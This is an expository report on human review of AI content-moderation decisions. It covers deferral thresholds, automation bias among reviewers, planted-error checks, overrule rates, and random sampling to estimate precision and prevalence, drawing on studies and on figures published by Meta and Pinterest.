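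In Hu's tests, models built for moderation were better calibrated on average than general-purpose models, though some missed many violations. The moderation models may also need correction, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that the best method depends on the task. Temperature correction worked better for judging a chatbot's responses, but for judging users' prompts it was usually better to measure the model's bias on a blank input and subtract it.

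Bachar and colleagues trained a second, simpler model to predict when a language model's decision was wrong. It used several measures of confidence, along with whether the language model had flagged missing evidence, such as a video's transcript, or a case the policy did not cover. They tested it on about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, using estimated costs for mistakes and reviews. Accepting every decision without review cost $127. Sending decisions to a person based on low confidence alone cost at least $132, because so many of the reviews were unnecessary. The second model cut the cost to $38 and the number of reviews from 331 to 148.

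The results on videos were less consistent. The second model cut costs for GPT-4o-mini from $37 to $22 but saved nothing for Qwen3-14B. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, trusting every decision was cheaper than any method of deferring. These results depend on the price of a review, which Bachar and colleagues set at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. If reviews were much cheaper than mistakes, as in the example above, unnecessary reviews would matter far less.

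### Why confidence is not enough

All of these methods send people the cases in which the system shows some sign of uncertainty. If the system is confident but wrong, nobody sees the mistake unless a user complains. If a platform automated the half of 100,000 cases in which the system was most confident, at Qwen2.5-32B's error rate of 4.4%, it would make 2,200 mistakes that no reviewer would see.

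The system may not learn from those mistakes either. Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that the system can learn from reviewers' decisions only on the posts it sends them. Suppose users invent a coded phrase for threats and the model gives posts containing it a score of 0.03. Those posts stay up without review, so the model never gets an example showing that they are threats.

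One remedy is a permanent holdout, which sends reviewers a random share of all cases, including those the system is confident about. If the share is 1%, reviewers have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of 500 posts affected by the same mistake, but only a 1% chance of seeing a mistake that affects a single post. Random deferral therefore exposes repeated faults well but helps few individual users. Lykouris and Weng suggest also sending posts whose labels would most improve the model, but no more than one at a time, so that these posts do not crowd out urgent cases.

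### Severity, novelty, language and public interest

The expected-cost rule can account for severity through the harm assigned to each error. If missing a death threat does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, the system may leave a post up only if its score p is 0.001 or less. But confirming that such low scores are accurate would take about 3,000 labelled posts with no threats among them. It is more practical to have a person review every possible threat to life, whatever its score.

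Meta has promised that people will keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, but this does not guarantee that a person will decide each case. Its examples of these decisions include appeals against disabled accounts but not the original decision to disable an account.

A severity rule also fails if the system doesn't recognise the threat. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review the threats promptly, and the journalist had to complain to employees she knew. After their first request for a review, Meta removed only a sexual insult. It found the threats after a second request and disabled the account. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Platforms therefore need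 a fast route to a reviewer for people who report threats against themselves, even when the system gives the post a low score.

New events and new slang need a different rule, because a model's confidence comes from older examples. Bachar and colleagues' system has two warnings that can help, one for missing evidence and one for a gap in the policy. Cases with missing evidence go to a senior reviewer. The people who write the policy can fix the gaps, and if they don't, reviewers may have to settle the same question thousands of times.

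Thresholds may also need to differ by language. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A platform could likewise send more cases to human review for languages in which it has tested the model less, but this helps only if it has reviewers who can read those languages.

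Posts about elections, wars or public health deserve extra attention because removing them wrongly harms readers as well as the author. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe how Facebook simulated its review queues to test rules of this kind. One rule ranked posts by

predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID-19, and the weights w set how much priority each topic gets. In the simulation, modest weights achieved at least half of the possible gain in reviews of these topics, with only a small loss of coverage elsewhere.

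### Crises

A crisis increases both the harm of missing a violation and the harm of removing evidence or news. According to the Oversight Board, after the attacks of 7 October 2023 Meta lowered the score at which its software removed violent and graphic posts in every language from Israel and Gaza. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports that the change made missed violations less likely when there were too few reviewers, but made wrongful removals more likely.

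Meta's software used a classifier's score to remove a post about Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then to reject the user's appeal. The Oversight Board found that no person had reviewed either decision. The lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. Meta had called the change temporary, but it was still in force on 11 December, more than two months later, according to PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*. An emergency threshold should have an expiry date, and a person should review posts that might document the crisis before the platform removes them.

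### When reviewers are scarce

Waits for review can rise sharply when reviewers are almost fully occupied. In a simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, giving reviewers in Texas an extra queue raised the share of their time spent on cases from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait for a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. A post usually stays up while it waits, so a long queue has much the same effect as deciding to leave posts up. If a post gets most of its views on the first day, reviewing it on the third day prevents little harm.

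A platform can keep the review queue from growing by sending fewer cases to it. In the expected-cost rule, this is the same as raising the cost of a review, because each review now delays others. The table uses the harms from the earlier example and an assumed even spread of cases across probabilities from 0 to 1.

| Cost of a review | Leaves the post up | Removes it | Share of cases sent to a person |
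|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.10 | From 0.95 | 85% |
| 2 | Up to 0.20 | From 0.90 | 70% |
| 4 | Up to 0.40 | From 0.80 | 40% |
| 6 | Up to 0.60 | From 0.70 | 10% |

If a platform lost about half its reviewers, it might have to move from the first row to the third. Of every 10,000 cases, the software would take over another 4,500. It would miss about 750 violations and wrongly remove about 190 posts, mistakes that accurate reviewers would have avoided. The platform could still truthfully say that people review uncertain cases, because it would only have changed which cases count as uncertain.

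Lykouris and Weng argue that thresholds should change with the review queue, since the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing. Under their rule, a post goes to a person if the expected harm of deciding without one is greater than the harm of delaying other posts' reviews, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this rule worked substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Their model assumes that reviewers are always right.

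The method makes good use of scarce reviewers, but it means the same post might get human review on a quiet morning and be removed automatically on a busy night. Users and regulators cannot tell this from a policy that promises human review of difficult cases. A platform could make it visible by recording every threshold change and publishing the share of cases that people decide in each language and policy area. For threats to life and permanent bans, it should set a minimum level of human review that does not fall when the queue grows, and keep enough reviewers to meet it.

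## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Passing a case to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices the system's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, makes reviewers less likely to notice them. A reviewer may approve a wrongful removal because the system recommended it, or overlook a threat because the system did not flag it. How often these mistakes happen depends on what the platform asks the reviewer to do, and on the reviewer's authority, time and information.

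### Approving, intervening and auditing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for three kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. In content moderation, being over the loop mostly means auditing decisions afterwards.

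| Job | Authority needed | Time needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each decision | To overrule the system without a penalty | Enough to read the post and form a view | The post, its context, the rule and the account's history |
| Intervene when something looks wrong | To pause the system for a whole language or policy | Enough warning to act before the harm spreads | Current error rates and random samples, including cases the system is sure about |
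| Audit afterwards | To have decisions reversed and the system changed | Enough to study a sample slowly | The original posts, and the model, prompt and policy behind each decision |

Only approval by a reviewer can reliably stop a mistake before it affects a user, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. A reviewer who decides 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If managers raise the quota to 2,000 because the AI has already suggested an answer, the reviewer has about 14 seconds per case, which is not enough time to read a long conversation.

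Intervention costs less, but a person can respond only to problems they learn about. If a system makes a million decisions a day and the person monitoring it looks at 300, that person never sees 99.97% of them. An audit comes too late for many users, although the company can use it to correct a repeated mistake for everyone affected. A company that only audits can still truthfully say that people oversee its AI, so the claim means little unless the company says which job those people do.

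### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasised that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Between them, those seven suggested that overseers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

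Green argues that people cannot reliably catch a machine's errors. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often overruling algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial. This raised detention rates, and the judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

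Green also objects that oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to junior staff. A moderator with 14 seconds per case would be exposed to that blame. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to seek public approval. A platform could gather such evidence during the advice stage of its rollout.

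*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. Moderators have expert knowledge of their rules, but those with high quotas have the same reason to hurry as online workers paid by the task.

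### Staff who overruled a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. It flags the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to overrule a flag. A technical fault then made the tool miscalculate some scores.

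*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases, and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations into reports that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the others, so staff seem to have had good reasons for investigating them.

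The result is only partly reassuring, because staff still investigated most of the wrongly flagged cases. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score did not cover, but the flag probably also influenced some decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the hotline staff did well because they could see the original records, had learned the job without the score and were free to disagree with it. The study used past decisions, so it could not test which of these mattered. Moderators may find errors harder to spot because they often see only the same post that the model processed, whereas the hotline staff had correct records that the tool had misread. Reviewers hired after the AI is introduced will also never have done the job without it.

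### When a person improves on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Much depended on which one was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns:

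| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works worst where reviewers are weak at the task, which is also where the platform has the best reason to automate. Meta says its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers. If that is true for a type of content, having reviewers approve every decision would probably produce worse results than the model alone. Reviewers should help more where they are still better than the model, for example on slang in a language with few speakers.

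The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested older AI. They also measured average performance, which can give a missed death threat the same weight as a wrongly hidden joke. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the worst mistakes.

People can also use their judgement before the system makes any decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that marked where a model could be trusted. The model then reported a comment only if it contained one of those keywords and the model classified it as toxic. These reports were more precise than those the model made alone, both on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data and on unfamiliar Reddit comments.

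On Wikipedia, the method also beat reporting every comment that contained a chosen word, but it did not on Reddit, where the model was weak. The workers were not moderators, and the study did not count violations outside their rules. Still, the method is a promising way to oversee a system that makes far more decisions than people can approve.

### Advice and explanations from language models

A language model can give reasons for its advice, which might help reviewers catch its mistakes or make those mistakes more convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on the AI, except when checking its answer was easier than doing the task alone. Highlighting the exact words that break a rule should therefore help reviewers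 more than a fluent paragraph about the post's overall tone.

In Lai and colleagues' experiment, explanations sped up the work without improving it. A list of the words the model relied on most led some workers to choose common swear words for their rules. Those words were poor guides on Reddit, so the rules were slightly worse.

The format of the advice can matter a great deal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. One group had no AI advice, another saw a single recommendation with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. In both groups with advice, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

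When the AI was wrong, 46% of people with a single recommendation still chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides. Seeing both sides helped even though the wrong law came with the stronger arguments. Plausible mistakes misled people most and irrelevant suggestions least. When the AI was right, people with a single recommendation did slightly better, at 87% against 82%, though the gap could be due to chance. They were also faster, with a median of 204 seconds against 236.

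The better format therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in 9% of cases, these figures imply that people would be right 83% of the time with a single recommendation and 81% with both sides. If it is wrong in 30%, as it might be on the difficult cases it passes to people, they would be right 74% of the time with a single recommendation and 80% with both sides. The two formats perform equally well when the AI is wrong in about 14% of cases. These participants were ordinary users, and trained reviewers may be harder to mislead, but a platform could easily run the same test on its own staff.

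Small details of the interface can discourage people from correcting the AI. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve a removal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the platform is encouraging approval, so the two choices should take the same effort.

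### Why people miss rare errors

As an AI system improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed the object they were looking for 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

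Suppose reviewers checking 10,000 AI decisions missed errors at the rates Wolfe found. If half the decisions were wrong, reviewers would catch 4,650 mistakes and miss 350. If 1% were wrong, they would catch 70 and miss 30. Users would be much better off with the more accurate AI, but its reviewers would read about 143 decisions for every mistake they caught. Their time would be better spent on cases where mistakes are more common or more harmful.

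Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other objects about as well as when they were common, but they required more evidence before reporting one. This shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be an overestimate.

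These experiments apply fairly directly to a reviewer searching a long video for a weapon. Judging a short post is closer to classification, where the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people without feedback widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who sees fewer real threats might therefore start treating rude remarks as threats and wrongly remove them. Moderators rarely get immediate feedback, so a platform should watch for both missed violations and wrongful removals.

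### Whether unused skill decays

Reviewers who mostly approve an AI's decisions may get worse at making their own. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. Four clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths, and doctors used it on some days but not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

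The decline may have other causes. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of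 0.69 lies outside that range, though the two studies counted different growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

The evidence for rapid decay is therefore weak, but long disuse is a more plausible danger. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who lost access to automated software after using it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. It also reports a trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

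Moderators' skills may go out of date faster than doctors' because slang and platform rules keep changing. New reviewers who begin with AI advice on every case may never learn to recognise the AI's mistakes.

### Which remedies work

*Trusting the Tool* reports that having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in tissue samples were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answers. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. They corrected 29 mistakes and abandoned 38 correct answers, so they would have done slightly better to keep their first judgements.

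A platform should therefore record the reviewer's first decision and, if it differs from the AI's, send the case to a second person without asking the first to reconsider. This takes as long as an ordinary review, so it best suits account bans, threats to life and a random share of other cases.

Planting known errors among real cases is another promising remedy. Airports in many countries already do this by inserting images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the real displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and told students whether they had found it, the students also found more of the Ts in the real displays, with few false alarms. Bursts of frequent targets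 also helped in earlier research but, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues then used two different targets and found that planting one did little to help people spot the other. A platform that plants only wrongful removals of English posts about nudity may therefore train its reviewers to find only those. It should plant recent mistakes from every language and policy area, including both wrongful removals and posts wrongly left up, and replace them often. The planted cases should be copies of settled ones, so that no user is harmed if a reviewer gets one wrong.

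Planted errors also measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, though slowly. If one case in a hundred is a planted error, a reviewer who decides 300 cases a day takes about 13 working days to see 40 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 30 of the 40 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 87%, so the results are more useful for judging a team than for disciplining one person.

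Limiting workloads is reasonable, though the evidence for it is less direct. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts give in to wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Extra seconds per case may not help with that. Becker and colleagues list several failed remedies, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Shorter sessions and more varied work seem more likely to keep reviewers attentive, but a platform should test this with its own planted cases.

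Rotating reviewers through the holdout gives them practice without AI advice, but this may not be enough to maintain their skills. The doctors in the Polish study kept working without AI on some days and still found fewer growths. Unassisted cases are still useful because they show whether reviewers' own accuracy is falling. New reviewers could spend their first months on these cases.

### What an overrule rate can show

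Platforms can easily count how often reviewers overrule the AI, and it is tempting to treat the result as a measure of oversight. A low rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that reviewers approve everything. A high rate could mean that they catch many mistakes or that they reject good advice, as Green's judges did. The rate combines three quantities:

overrule rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, h is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers overrule, and f is the share of correct decisions that they overrule. The invented teams below each check 1,000 decisions.

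| | AI's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Correct decisions overruled | Overrule rate | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor AI, reviewers who approve nearly everything | 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| Poor AI, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| Good AI, reviewers who distrust it | 20 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100 |

Of two teams that both have an overrule rate of 2%, one leaves 4 mistakes and the other leaves 80. In the last row, the reviewers make the results five times worse than the AI's own. A target for the overrule rate would be both uninformative and harmful, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting decisions at random.

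A platform needs to know h and f separately. It can estimate h from planted errors and f from planted correct decisions, and check both against expert judgements on a sample of real cases. In the child-welfare study, staff overruled 34% of all mandatory flags. That rate alone is little evidence of how good their judgement was, but they overruled 43% of the wrong flags, so they had some ability to tell which flags to distrust.

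A sudden change in the overrule rate is still a reason to investigate. If the rate falls from 10% to 2% in a week, the platform may have installed a better model, raised the reviewers' quota or made the button for disagreeing harder to find.

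## Measuring errors after launch by random sampling

Planted errors show how well reviewers check an AI's decisions, but most of its decisions never reach a reviewer. To estimate how often those decisions are wrong, a platform has to keep drawing cases at random after launch and have people judge them again. It needs one sample of the content the system removed and another of the content users saw.

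### What the two samples measure

Platforms can estimate precision from a random sample of enforcement actions. If experts judge 1,000 sampled removals and find that 90 broke no rule, precision is about 91%. The sample can't include missed violations, because the system took no action on them.

To find missed violations, the platform randomly samples views, which are occasions when a post appeared on somebody's screen, and people judge the posts. The share of sampled views that show violating content is an estimate of prevalence, which counts each post in proportion to its views. Meta includes views from before it removed a post, so its prevalence figure rises when enforcement is slow as well as when violations are missed.

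Both of Meta's samples have gaps. The sample of views covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of all views, and excludes private messages. The sample of enforcement actions covers most actions, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta uses it to estimate the share of actions against content that were correct, so it does not show how many accounts Meta wrongly disabled. Meta labels its samples in "multiple languages" but enforces its rules in many more, so neither figure reflects mistakes in the unsampled languages.

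User reports are cheaper than a sample of views, but they are a poor substitute. Dobi and colleagues point out that users under-report many harms, and that some users never report violating content, because they went looking for it. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with the number of reports that turned out to be correct. Appeals are a similarly poor measure of wrongful removals, since many people never appeal and others appeal correct decisions. Meta also doesn't offer appeals where it sees "extreme safety concerns". If a platform makes its appeal form harder to find, appeals will fall even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

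Platforms also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before anyone reported it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech, but acknowledges that the rate does not show what Meta misses. If software finds 10 of 100 violations and nobody reports the other 90, the proactive rate is 100%.

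### How many cases to label

For a simple random sample, the number of labels needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²,

where p is the expected share and h is the margin of error, half the width of the 95% confidence interval. The size of the platform hardly matters, so a sample that is large enough for a million removals is also large enough for a billion.

| Quantity | Margin of error | Labels needed |
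|---|---|---|
| Precision of 91% | 1 point | 3,150 |
| Precision of 91% | 0.5 points | 12,600 |
| Prevalence of 0.10% | 0.02 points | 96,000 |
| Prevalence of 0.10% | 0.01 points | 384,000 |

Measuring prevalence takes far more labels because violations are rare. Among 384,000 random views, only about 384 show violating content, and the margin of error depends mostly on the number of violating views. At 300 labels a day, one person would need 10.5 working days to label the 3,150 removals and 1,280 to label the 384,000 views.

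Severe errors, such as leaving up a credible death threat, may be so rare that a sample contains none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Finding no severe errors in 3,150 cases shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without a severe error, and even then a system that closes a million reports of threats a month could mishandle 100 of them.

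Finding one severe error among the 30,000 raises the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300. The bound is valid only if labellers recognise every severe error they see. If they missed 30% of them, as people did with the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment, finding none in the sample would show only that the rate was below 1 in 7,000.

Meta publishes upper limits of this kind for violations that people rarely see. It gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda. Establishing that limit with a simple random sample would take about 7,500 views with no violations. Meta warns that such a limit can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point without any real change on the platform.

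### Sampling risky content more often

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed by dividing content into categories, called strata, and sampling more heavily from those where violations are likely. Meta, for example, samples more from Groups when violations are more common there than in the main feed. The platform must then reweight the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its actual share of views. In the invented example below, a classifier rates 1% of views as risky and the platform labels 100,000 views in total.

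| | Risky views | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all views | 1% | 99% |
| Views labelled | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Violations found | 800 | 18 |
| Rate in the group | 8% | 0.02% |
| Contribution to prevalence | 0.08 points | 0.02 points |

Adding the two contributions gives a prevalence of 0.10%. Without reweighting, the platform would divide 818 violations by 100,000 views and get 0.82%, about eight times the reweighted figure. The margin of error is about 0.011 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 340,000 views to achieve the same margin.

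The sample should include views that the classifier rates as safe. Labelling 90,000 of these views finds only 18 violations, but those 18 represent a fifth of all views of violating content, and the classifier failed to recognise them. Pinterest's method therefore gives every post some chance of selection, including posts without a score.

Pinterest selects posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. This raised the share of violations in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues simulated what happens when the risk score gets worse. The estimates remained correct on average, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score widened the intervals even more. When they raised it to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few posts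 with very large weights dominated the estimate.

Samples of removals also need to be stratified by policy. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 5 million posts for violence with 60% precision, overall precision would be 94.4%. If precision on violence then fell to 40%, the overall figure would fall only to 94.1%. A random sample of 3,150 removals would include about 52 for violence. Meta measures precision for each policy but presents it as a total across policies, in which a failure like this would be almost invisible.

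### When the labels are wrong

The sample-size formula accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that every label is correct. To reduce labelling mistakes, Meta may have two people judge a case and a third break ties. If three people each mislabel 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority vote of three reviewers with the decision of a single reviewer on adult content that experts had labelled. The majority vote was 3.6 percentage points more accurate. The share of violations it found was 4.0 points higher, and the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged was 2.8 points lower.

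A vote doesn't help if all three people misread the rule in the same way, so Pinterest compares reviewers' decisions with one another and with the experts' answers. If reviewers often disagree, the policy may be unclear or the training may be poor. If they agree with one another but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding and need to be retrained on that rule.

Raw agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two labellers each call 3% of views violating and agree on 95% of all views. Two people who flagged 3% at random would agree 94.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

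κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Meta's published figures

Meta put its precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and at around 91% and 92% by the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8% while language models were reportedly taking over much of the reviewers' work. This is evidence against the fear that the change would greatly increase wrongful removals, but it is not conclusive, because overall precision also rises if easy cases such as spam become a larger share of removals.

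Meta's claim that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025 fits the same precision figures:

share of content wrongly removed = share of content removed × share of removals that are wrong.

Meta removed less than 1% of content, and about a tenth of those removals were wrong, so it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article by Nightingale on a conservative news site, gives the numbers of wrongful removals that Meta reported for the quarter. The table assumes precision of exactly 90% and 87%, and 200 billion new items, the smallest number that "hundreds of billions" could mean.

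| | Facebook | Instagram | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 36.5 million | 16.2 million | 52.7 million |
| Implied removals | 365 million | 125 million | 490 million |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Share of all content wrongly removed | – | – | 0.026% |

Meta was wrongly removing more than half a million items a day, although the problem looks negligible as a share of all content, as in the last row. That share helps in judging how much enforcement disrupts ordinary activity, while precision is more relevant to someone whose post Meta has just removed. The number of wrongful removals can also fall without any gain in accuracy because, as Social Media Today noted, a company that removes less content will make fewer mistakes of this kind.

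The prevalence figures are harder to interpret, because Meta has repeatedly attributed increases to changes in its own labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave this explanation for a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and reported "no actual increase" in views. Meta attributed two more rises in the second half of 2025 largely or wholly to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

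The explanation is plausible, since better-trained labellers should recognise more violations. But if it is correct, users had previously been seeing more nudity than Meta reported. Meta's margins of error don't reflect this problem, and the rise in late 2025 was much larger than the width of the published ranges. An auditor's statement in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) had warned that different acceptable measurement techniques "can result in materially different measurements".

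A platform can separate the two effects by having newly trained labellers judge an old sample again. If they find 50% more violations in the same views, a 50% rise in the published figure reflects the new training. Pinterest similarly has its experts relabel the same posts under the new rules when a policy changes. Meta's explanation would be much more convincing if it published such a comparison.

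Some changes in the series have causes other than labelling. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, which Meta credited to adjustments in its detection software. The rise in 2026 that Meta attributed to real-world events cancelled out this decrease. Meta had also acknowledged that violent content on Facebook rose in the second quarter of 2025 because of its efforts to reduce wrongful removals. Since reducing wrongful removals can raise prevalence, platforms need to publish measures of both.

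### AI as the measuring instrument

In March 2026 Meta said it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook. The reduction may well be real, but Meta seems to have changed its enforcement and the way it measures prevalence at about the same time. Confirming the reduction requires a comparison using human labels from both periods.

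Pinterest's AI system labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as people did, and produces estimates daily instead of monthly or quarterly. With 50,000 labels a day for one policy, it can usually detect a 6% change in prevalence from one week to the next, whereas a platform that waits for a quarterly figure may not notice a fault for months.

The main danger with rare violations is that the AI wrongly flags harmless content. If it finds a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless views, then

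measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence).

Suppose true prevalence is 0.10%, the AI finds 90% of violations, and it wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless views. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, and more than half of the apparent violations are harmless. A platform that knows r and f can reverse the formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

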